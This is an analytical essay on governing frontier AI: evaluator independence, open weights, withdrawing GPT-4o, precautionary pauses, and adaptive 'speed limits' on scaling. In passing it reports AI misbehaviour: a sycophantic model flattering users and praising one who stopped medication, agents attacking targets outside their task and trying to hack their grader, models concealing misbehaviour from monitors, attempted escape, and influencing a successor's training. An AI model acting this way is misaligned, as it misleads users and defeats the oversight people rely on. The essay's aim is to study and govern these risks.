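*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some of its employees have close social ties to them. It is also small, and Anthropic can revoke its access. The ties are a weaker objection than they seem, since METR has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. METR's lack of authority is a stronger objection. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors belong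 to an agency that can give the bank orders, whereas METR can report a danger but cannot stop a release.

### Restricted access, open weights and use inside the company

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. This is a sensible form of containment, because defenders can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable tool. It also raises a fairness problem, since a volunteer who maintains widely used software faces the same attackers as a large security company and may not get the same access.

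The advantage does not last long. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had hacking abilities similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Restricting a closed model therefore gives defenders a few months, which helps only if they use that time to repair software.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them and run the model privately. Independent researchers can study the model closely, and no company can take it away from people who depend on it. But anyone can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see how people use the copies, correct them or recall them. Releasing the weights therefore rules out the correction of mistakes that the case for experimenting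 depends on.

A developer must therefore learn what it can about a model before releasing it. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI retrained the larger one as a determined attacker might, to make it as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model stayed below the company's "High" risk level. This was the right kind of test, though it could not show what people would be able to do with the model a year later, using better methods. As the two-period example showed, even a mediocre test can be worth waiting for when nobody can undo a release.

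Companies also use new models before making them available to anyone else, which Stix and colleagues call internal deployment. Anthropic's August report, for example, covered an unreleased "Model 2" that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Staff may give such a model wider permissions and fewer safeguards than customers get, and may use it to help build its successor. Internal deployment can therefore cause harm before the public experiment starts.

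Governments supervise this stage in some other dangerous industries. Stix and colleagues note that people who work with dangerous pathogens, or develop new chemicals and pesticides, face safety assessments and limits on access before they have anything to sell. For AI the checks are mostly voluntary. Anthropic says it carries out a review before internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but as a pilot with the companies' cooperation. In June METR (2026) judged regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checks only at each public release. Regular assessments would also suit current risks, which AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes are emerging earlier, during development.

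### Withdrawing GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing to ChatGPT users an update to GPT-4o, then its main model. The new version flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had released a model that flattered users too much. It had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway.

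OpenAI had also run a small trial with a comparison group, but it failed to detect that the new version's flattery was a problem. The people who tried the new version liked it, and because people tend to like flattery, the fault itself could have raised their approval. A larger trial would have produced the same result with more statistical confidence.

Even so, this was a successful experiment in van de Poel's sense. The fault appeared within days, users could describe it, and OpenAI still had the old version and was willing to restore it.

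Removing GPT-4o altogether was much harder. OpenAI took it out of ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, some of them as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, and users protested again.

Some of these people preferred the old model's style or had built their work around it, so the protests do not prove widespread dependence. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies. The update had been in use for only four days, whereas GPT-4o had been in use for fifteen months, long enough to become entrenched. If a company has to withdraw a model because people have become too dependent on it, the most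 dependent users are likely to resist the most.

Testers, too, have shown that they can stop. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Governments have less practice at stopping. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, but a recall would not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

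### People who did not agree to take part

Users know that they are talking to an AI system, and companies warn them that it makes mistakes. Users are less likely to know when the system changes. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. People can stop using a chatbot unless their employer or school requires it. They can also protest, as GPT-4o's admirers did, but getting a model restored does not give them a say in how a company tests or monitors the next one.

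Non-users have hardly any choice. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to join an experiment and could not have refused. People also cannot opt out of receiving fraudulent messages written with AI, or of living in a town whose hospital has been hacked with its help. Democratic approval has to stand in for their consent. EU legislators did at least debate general-purpose models and set duties for their developers. No US federal law requires frontier models to be approved before release. AISI tests models for an elected government, but says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

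Protection for vulnerable people has come late. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, had sued the company a month earlier. Character.AI also faced lawsuits before it banned open-ended chat for minors.

Compensation depends mostly on lawsuits. OpenAI's 2024 terms for American consumers limited its liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the past year, whichever was greater. Such a term does not bind non-users, but they have to show what harmed them. Authors could do this because Anthropic's files recorded which pirated books it had downloaded to train its models, and in 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion. But someone who loses their savings to a fraudster will rarely discover whether a model wrote the message, or which model it was.

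### Which conditions the companies meet

The verdicts differ sharply between a model that a company runs on its own computers and one whose weights it publishes.

| Condition | Run by the company | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Other means of learning first | Partly met | Partly met |
| 2. Monitoring | Partly met | Unmet |
| 3. Ability and will to adapt or stop | Partly met | Unmet |
| 4. Containment | Partly met | Unmet |
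| 5. Deliberate scaling | Partly met | Unmet |
| 6. Flexibility, no lock-in | Partly met | Partly met |
| 7. Resilience | Partly met | Partly met |
| 8. Expected social benefit | Met | Met |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Partly met | Unmet |
| 10. Information for subjects | Partly met | Partly met |
| 11. Democratic approval | Partly met in the EU | Partly met in the EU |
| 12. Influence for subjects | Unmet | Unmet |
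| 13. Freedom to withdraw | Met only for users | Met only for users |
| 14. Protection of vulnerable people | Partly met | Unmet |
| 15. Fair distribution | Unproven | Unproven |
| 16. Reversibility or compensation | Partly met | Unmet |

Companies scale up deliberately when they release a model to selected organisations first, but a general release still reaches a very large public almost at once. Responsibility is fairly clear for a model's technical faults but unclear for its effects on schools or jobs, which no company has committed to measuring. Resilience gets a middling verdict because people can choose among several suppliers and can still do most things without AI, though they will be less able to do without it as they hand over more of their work.

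Publishing a model's weights fails the two most important conditions for expanding an experiment, because nobody can monitor all the copies or stop people from using them. A developer can therefore justify publishing weights only with evidence gathered beforehand, including a convincing case that society could tolerate the worst likely misuse. For models that companies run themselves, whether a release is justified depends on the harm.

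The experimental approach works for harms like sycophancy, which appeared quickly and in conversations that people could share. OpenAI could then restore the previous version of the model. The approach also works for many wrong answers and, once people start sharing them, for tricks that get round a model's safeguards.

The approach works less well for slow effects on learning, work and relationships. Nearly everybody gets a new model at the same time, so there is no comparison group, and companies can't tell whether students are learning less from how often they ask for help. Governments could create a comparison group without the companies. An education ministry that gave an AI tutor to half its schools for two years would learn more about these effects than it could from billions of chat records.

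A few months without reported incidents after release is weak evidence that a model is safe from rare and deliberate misuse, because attackers may not have succeeded yet or may have gone unnoticed. The evidence is even weaker for misbehaviour that a model conceals from its monitors, since wider use then produces more records without revealing the problem. A public release also comes too late to test for harms that begin during internal use or would be too large for anyone to reverse.

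## Restricting frontier AI until more is known

Releasing a model and watching what happens is a poor way to learn about irreparable damage. Some scientists, campaigners and legislators therefore want to stop companies from building or releasing the most capable models until there is better evidence about them.

1. Some failures of advanced AI would affect the whole world and be irreversible.
2. Trial and error works only if people survive the error and can still correct it.
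3. Present evidence cannot exclude such failures.
4. Those who want to proceed should therefore have to show that it is safe enough to do so.

### Learning without trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the second premise in *Existential Risks* (2002). He calls a danger endurable if the people it strikes can recover or cope, and terminal if it kills them or cripples them for good. An existential risk is both terminal and global. People have learned to handle epidemics, car accidents and reactor failures by living through many of them. Nobody could learn from an existential disaster this way, so Bostrom concludes that people must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it has ever happened.

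Bostrom's earliest man-made case is the atomic bomb. Before the first test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk because the people involved could not at first be sure. Hans Bethe and others settled the question without an experiment, by calculating that the burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it. They could do this because they already had a good theory of nuclear reactions, whereas no comparable theory predicts what a trained AI model will do.

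Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, describe two ways people might be unable to correct a mistake with AI. A system could copy itself onto so many computers that no single switch could turn it off. Or power grids, communications and banks could come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would be a disaster. The second is an extreme form of entrenchment, and it could happen even if the system did not resist being shut down.

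A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) objects that a disaster that kills a large part of humanity is much more likely than one that kills everybody. Survivors could learn from a partial disaster, but that is hardly a reason to risk one, and they could not fix the problem if they had lost control of whatever caused it.

The third premise is true but too easy to satisfy, because evidence almost never rules out a disaster completely. EU judges did not let officials require insecticide makers to prove zero risk, and Gardiner limits his core principle to realistic catastrophes. So the argument needs some positive reason for concern. The models' attacks on real organisations during tests in 2026 and METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence provide some. But METR attributed the low risk from current models mainly to their limited abilities, so the premise is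 considerably stronger for future models than for those on sale now.

### A legal duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors in Hong Kong, argue that governments already have a duty to regulate this risk. They start from the precautionary principle, which treaties and tribunals first applied to the environment and later to public health. In 2011 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that governments sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions once there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. Druzin and colleagues would apply the same reasoning to AI.

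They then turn to the right to life, partly because courts and committees already hear complaints about it. The UN Human Rights Committee says that governments must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a government can breach this duty even if nobody dies. The threat need not come from a person, and it may be years away. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, so the duty falls on the governments that could regulate them. Those governments may also be held responsible for harm to people in other countries.

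Each step stretches the law somewhat. The WTO's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle still had no authoritative formulation outside environmental law. One case Druzin and colleagues rely on is a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about Australia's response to climate change. The Human Rights Committee considered what rising seas might do over the next 10 to 15 years but found that Australia had not violated the islanders' right to life.

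Even if the duty exists, a government might meet it by requiring tests and incident reports. To justify keeping products off the market, Druzin and colleagues also have to reverse the burden of proof, so that developers may not sell a system until they fully understand its possible adverse effects. This comes close to the strongest reading of the precautionary principle. They admit that the reversal lacks sufficient international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay.

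Their practical argument is better than their legal one. Whoever creates a danger usually has most of the information about it, as AI companies certainly do. Governments have also accepted the burden of proof in a narrow case. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, governments that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

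### What each proposal would restrict

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months so that developers and outside experts could write shared safety protocols. It said governments should impose a moratorium if companies refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No company paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that year.

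The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), published in October, proposes a narrower restriction with no fixed end date. It calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Less capable AI would still be allowed, but a developer may not know in advance which training run would produce superintelligence. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, as Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*.

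Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead regulate releases. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. He had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the bill as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve an advanced model before its release, and independent organisations would test it. In their view, the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

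Some people have gone to court instead of waiting for Congress. On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to halt frontier AI development (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. Those warnings lend support to the third premise. The legal case is harder to make, because private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition statute must show that they have already lost money or property, and the harm these plaintiffs fear most lies in the future. Florida is separately trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards,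 according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, and confidence that the risks are manageable |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support |
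| MONITOR Act | Releasing an advanced model without approval | The regulator's approval of that model |
| 2026 lawsuit | Further development of the most advanced models | A court's decision to end or change its order |

The evidence a developer can offer depends on when a restriction applies. Nobody can test a model before training it, so a company asking for permission to train has to argue from earlier models, its methods and its safeguards. A company asking for permission to release can offer test results from the model itself, but its staff may already have used the model for months.

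How much a rule restricts AI also depends on what happens if the evaluators are late. Under a licensing rule, the model stays off the market until somebody approves it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a weaker design, in which a government agency must evaluate each model but cannot block it, and the developer may release the model if the agency misses a deadline. Under that design, an understaffed agency would restrict very little. A Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). MONITOR would leave stronger state laws in place.

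### What people could learn during a pause

Critics of a pause object that the systems people fear most do not exist yet, so researchers cannot study them during the pause. This matters because, in Gans's model, waiting has little value unless it produces evidence.

Supporters can reply that much of the missing knowledge concerns methods, which researchers can develop on existing models. For example, they could look for ways to tell whether signs of a test are changing a model's behavior, or to detect reasoning that the model does not write down. AISI similarly used its own pause in 2026 to make its hacking tests safer.

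The reply is good but has limits. Test awareness became a serious problem for evaluators only with models after GPT-4, so a six-month pause in 2023 would have given them little chance to study it. Researchers would learn more from a pause now, because current models already show several of the problems they need to solve. Supporters of a pause would make a stronger case by listing the questions they expect to answer and saying how long the work should take.

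### Delayed benefits

The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI brings substantial and certain benefits, whereas experts disagree about whether it poses any existential risk. He would postpone regulating that risk until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, which requires choosing the cheapest way to reach a goal but not fully comparing costs and benefits. They add that Sunstein, whom opponents of AI regulation often cite, accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability.

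This shows that Sunstein is a poor ally for the opponents, but it does not make the lost benefits disappear. A rough calculation gives some idea of their weight. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, and that a one-year pause puts this off by a year, at a cost of 6 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the pause saves more of them than it costs if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

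6 million / 8 billion = 0.00075

or 0.075 percentage points. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the figure rises to 0.375 points.

Both figures are low, and counting future generations would make them lower still, but they refer to the reduction in risk, not the risk itself. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent still has to explain how the pause would lower it to 9.9 per cent. If nobody learns or changes anything during the pause, it only postpones the same danger to the following year.

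### Rivals who carry on

If only some developers stop, the others catch up, and they may be less careful. Leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up most of their lead.

The 2023 letter anticipated this by calling for a pause that included all the key developers and that outsiders could verify. Training the largest models takes big computing centres, which governments can find more easily than software. Druzin and colleagues are less optimistic, writing that the barriers to building AI are falling fast and that people have only a limited ability to contain its spread. If so, the danger is greater but a prohibition is harder to enforce, which complicates the argument that governments must act.

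Rival companies sometimes hold back together. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on the industry to slow down, OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. On 29 September, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with President Trump. These steps were voluntary, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about six weeks after the accord. They show that companies can agree to restraint under public pressure, but not that the restraint would last if a foreign competitor caught up.

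### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) dispute the premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because people had to reorganise their work around it. They expect AI to be adopted slowly too, which would leave time to correct mistakes. They also think people can control very capable systems by fairly ordinary means, such as audits, restricted permissions and fail-safes. They consider estimates of extinction risk too poorly founded to guide policy.

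They therefore favor resilience over restriction. For example, they would protect people from fraudulent emails written with AI by improving email filters instead of trying to build a model that nobody can misuse. They also warn that restricting who may develop powerful models would concentrate the technology in a few companies, so that one failure or theft would do more damage. This is a real drawback of licensing, and MONITOR's supporters should address it.

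Events in 2026 are relevant to the question of control but do not settle it. A configuration error let Anthropic's models into other organisations' computers, which shows that ordinary controls can fail through routine mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people noticed the incidents and tightened the tests, as one would expect with a normal technology.

The disagreement is mostly about whether there would be enough warning before a disaster. Resilience is the better policy if failures grow gradually, because each one prepares people for the next. But resilience depends on people being able to recover, so it would come too late if a system could cause irreversible damage the first time it failed badly. Better email filters and more secure software would be worth having in either case.

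### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio and about 100 other experts prepared for governments, calls the choice of when to act an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to prevent harm, particularly if models' abilities jump suddenly. This dilemma resembles Collingridge's control dilemma, but with much less time between the early and late stages.

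Small island states faced the same problem in the climate negotiations. In 1991 Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, said of waiting for conclusive evidence, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." McGinnis takes the opposite side and would wait until regulators know more.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before any regulation is not neutral. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before. Tobacco companies spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and his colleagues fear the same could happen with AI.

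They propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They list fifteen goals for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A government needs less evidence to justify these rules than a ban, because they do much less harm if the danger turns out to be small.

This seems right, and Anthropic's redaction of the evidence that METR found most informative illustrates the problem well. But the argument does not extend to halting development, which is expensive and needs a stronger justification. Incident reports are also more informative about frequent failures than about a catastrophe that has never happened. The most useful reports for understanding such a catastrophe would describe near misses, such as an attempted escape that a monitor caught.

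### No agreed exit test

A restriction "until more is known" needs to specify how much knowledge is enough. Nakao (2025), in *Accountability of Generative AI*, points out that people have not agreed how safe generative AI should be or what risk is acceptable, whereas a new medicine has to pass clinical trials. The 2025 statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" does not specify which scientists count or how many may disagree. Opponents of AI could then keep the restriction in place indefinitely, or a government under commercial pressure could declare the condition met.

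Biologists once began a research pause without a test for when to end it, and agreed on one within months. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, researchers agreed that most of the work could resume under containment matched to the estimated hazard, sometimes using bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. Their task was easier than that of AI developers because they were a small, mostly publicly funded community, and few of them had products to sell.

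For AI, a test could include planted faults. Independent evaluators would train models to misbehave in hidden ways and ask the developer to find the faults with the same methods it uses on its own models. If those methods detected 95 per cent of such faults, the chance of finding 60 out of 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 per cent. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the methods detect more than 95 per cent of faults like the planted ones, though faults that arise by themselves may be harder to find.

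No such test can determine how much remaining risk people should accept. Nakao would put that question to the public through citizens' juries and similar meetings, which would also make the "public support" in the 2025 statement somewhat more concrete.

### Ordinary and irreversible harms

The first premise of the precautionary argument is false for ordinary harms, such as flattery, wrong answers and most fraud. People can see the damage, withdraw or repair the model, and compensate at least some of the victims. Regulators can still restrict a product, but they should weigh the costs and benefits as they would for any other.

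Some of these harms are terrible for their victims, and a teenager's death is irreversible. Bostrom himself warns that calling a danger endurable does not make it acceptable. But a government can respond with age limits, product redesign and liability without stopping the development of more capable models.

When the possible harm is both global and irreversible, the argument for restriction is right to put the burden of proof on developers. A developer cannot justify a step by promising to learn from its failure if the failure would leave nobody able to use the lesson. How much to restrict depends on whether there is a realistic route to disaster and whether the restriction would make disaster less likely. The argument therefore supports requiring proof of safety before particular dangerous steps more strongly than it supports halting all frontier development.

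Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone start a pandemic is one such step. Humanity would probably survive the pandemic and learn from it, but millions might die first, and nobody could recall the model. Another is letting AI systems develop their successors without effective human review. The approval MONITOR would require before release might prevent the publication of dangerous weights, but it would probably come too late to stop AI systems from developing successors inside the company. The SAFE AI Act, a rival bill that Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three now before Congress, would also require testing before internal use.

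## Pacing frontier AI as evidence arrives

A government can limit how fast companies scale up their frontier AI models and change the limit as evidence comes in. Supporters call this pacing, and it is a middle course between halting frontier AI and letting companies set its speed. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

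### An adaptive speed limit

An adaptive speed limit caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, and the regulator resets the cap as evidence arrives. In the economic models described earlier, people learn either by waiting or by using the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning and how they interact, since a side effect may appear only after people have used a technology widely for a long time.

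In the model, a company chooses the technology's scale in each period and can never reduce it. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a larger scale magnifies the effect. The company takes more risk than society would choose, because it captures too much of the gain or bears too little of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator.

A small example shows why a cap helps. A hypothetical technology can run for two years at a scale of 0, 1 or 10. Each year, it brings a benefit of 1 per unit of scale if it is safe, or a loss of 3 per unit if it is harmful. It has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Running it at scale 1 for the first year reveals whether it is safe. The company running it bears a third of any loss.

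| Policy | Average value to society | Average value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Scale 10 at once | −4 | 8 |
| Scale 1, then 10 if safe | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Without a cap, the company goes straight to scale 10. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, which is 1 in the first year and 10 in the second if the evidence is good. The company may still go slower. If the company privately knew from the start that the technology was harmful, it would stay out, because bearing even a third of the harm would be a loss. Society's average result would then rise to 7.7.

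Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds generally. The cap leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the company knows and however much more risk it accepts than society does. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Koh and Sanguanmoo call the cap robust in this sense.

The cap is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would never later have a reason to replace it. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to give way can act to make that happen. Some rules that also pay the company are equally robust, but the regulator would later want to change the payments. The plain cap is the only robust rule that needs no binding promise, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales.

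These results are narrower than they may seem. The "worst case" covers uncertainty about what the company knows and wants, but not error in the regulator's own estimate of the chance of harm, so a regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high. Time-consistency also assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same, whereas the EPA's aims on soot changed. And the model assumes that the regulator can see the technology's scale and prevent the company from exceeding the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

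### What a regulator could limit

For frontier AI, "scale" could mean computing power, ability or the use of AI to build more AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants countries to delay superintelligence until 2040. In August the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, a tentative set of options that the US government could adopt alone.

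| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves customers | Companies can prepare training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when models are less dangerous |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide which work counts as AI research |
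| Cap on risk | At most a 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors have to judge the risk, and companies will press them |

The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest option, and move to the others as auditors become ready. Companies would have to publish their safety research because outsiders can hardly tell it from work that makes models more capable. A company that labeled capability research as safety research would then pay for the computing power and share the results with its rivals.

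The AI Futures Project prefers the cap on risk if assessors can run it well, because it rewards a company for making its models safer as well as for slowing down. For example, a company that caught a model trying to influence its successor's training would have a reason to withdraw that model. But 1 per cent a month is a very high limit. If three companies each ran that risk for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 per cent. The group points out that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

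It is confident that strict pacing should begin by the time of what it calls the Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether strict limits would already be worthwhile.

### When a ceiling and a deadline conflict

A strict cap on risk could delay a company for so long that a less careful rival overtakes it. The economist Li Gan studies this conflict in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan follows AI development from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Companies divide their computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The monthly hazard of irreversibly losing control of AI is

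hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e⁻ˢ

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time *S* grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves. A hazard of *H* lasting one month means a probability of 1 − e⁻ᴴ.

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month for three companies combined. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival would need about that long to catch up. Development may therefore take at most 30 months.

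Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down, *S* must reach ln 57, or about 4.05. Even with all computing power devoted to safety research, *S* grows by only about 0.236 a month, so the work takes at least

4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

At the productivity Gan assumes, the safety research takes 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 months. If it is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, and no policy can keep both promises. Keeping both requires at least 17.2/30, or about 57 per cent, of the assumed productivity.

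A workable policy needs somewhat more, because companies must also develop the models. In Gan's version, they spend the first year entirely on safety research. By then their computing power has quadrupled, so they can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of their computing power and use the rest for safety research. This works if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed. At that level, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the full-speed scenario.

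Under the policy, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The loss is this small because the later services are worth much more than the early ones. But customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and it is hard to see how a company would pay its bills during that time. If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed level, 7.5 months of initial safety research would be enough, the loss would fall to 4.1 per cent, and the risk would again be about 8 per cent.

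The main inputs are based on judgment, not measurement. The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year's lead are judgments from the AI Futures Project, which offered its risk figures "for the sake of example". Gan derived the productivity of safety research from another of the group's guesses, that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 per cent. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe. The 8 per cent therefore depends on the scenario's assumptions and is not a forecast.

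The conflict between a low ceiling and a short delay does not depend on these numbers. Nobody can promise both without evidence of how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could be harmful, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's scenario, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares would then raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points.

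The best time for a slowdown depends on whether safety knowledge from today's models helps make later ones safe. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late, when more capable models could help with safety research. Gan finds that a year's pause for safety research should come at the start if early knowledge keeps its value. If half of that knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive, the best time is about nine months in, but waiting until then reduces the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

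### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that researchers could now use extra time well, whereas a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach people much about dangerous behaviour. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He believes "an extra year or two" of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

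His plan has three steps: placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, getting companies and governments in democratic countries to agree on limits, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He had already called for mandatory testing in June, when Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

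Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after training it, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* adds that government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases.

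Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), it also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January. Anthropic says the time helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from losing control, which makes the total delay 6 × 14 = 84 days. That may overstate the delay, because the company can continue its research with older models during each wait. Safety researchers may use the new model at once, which gives them a short head start. But METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research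 lasted from August to October, so two weeks leaves little time for outside scrutiny.

Another objection is that Amodei should not be the one to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good reason to distrust voluntary limits, but a weaker reason to reject a law that would also bind Anthropic.

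### Existing rules and the SAFE AI Act

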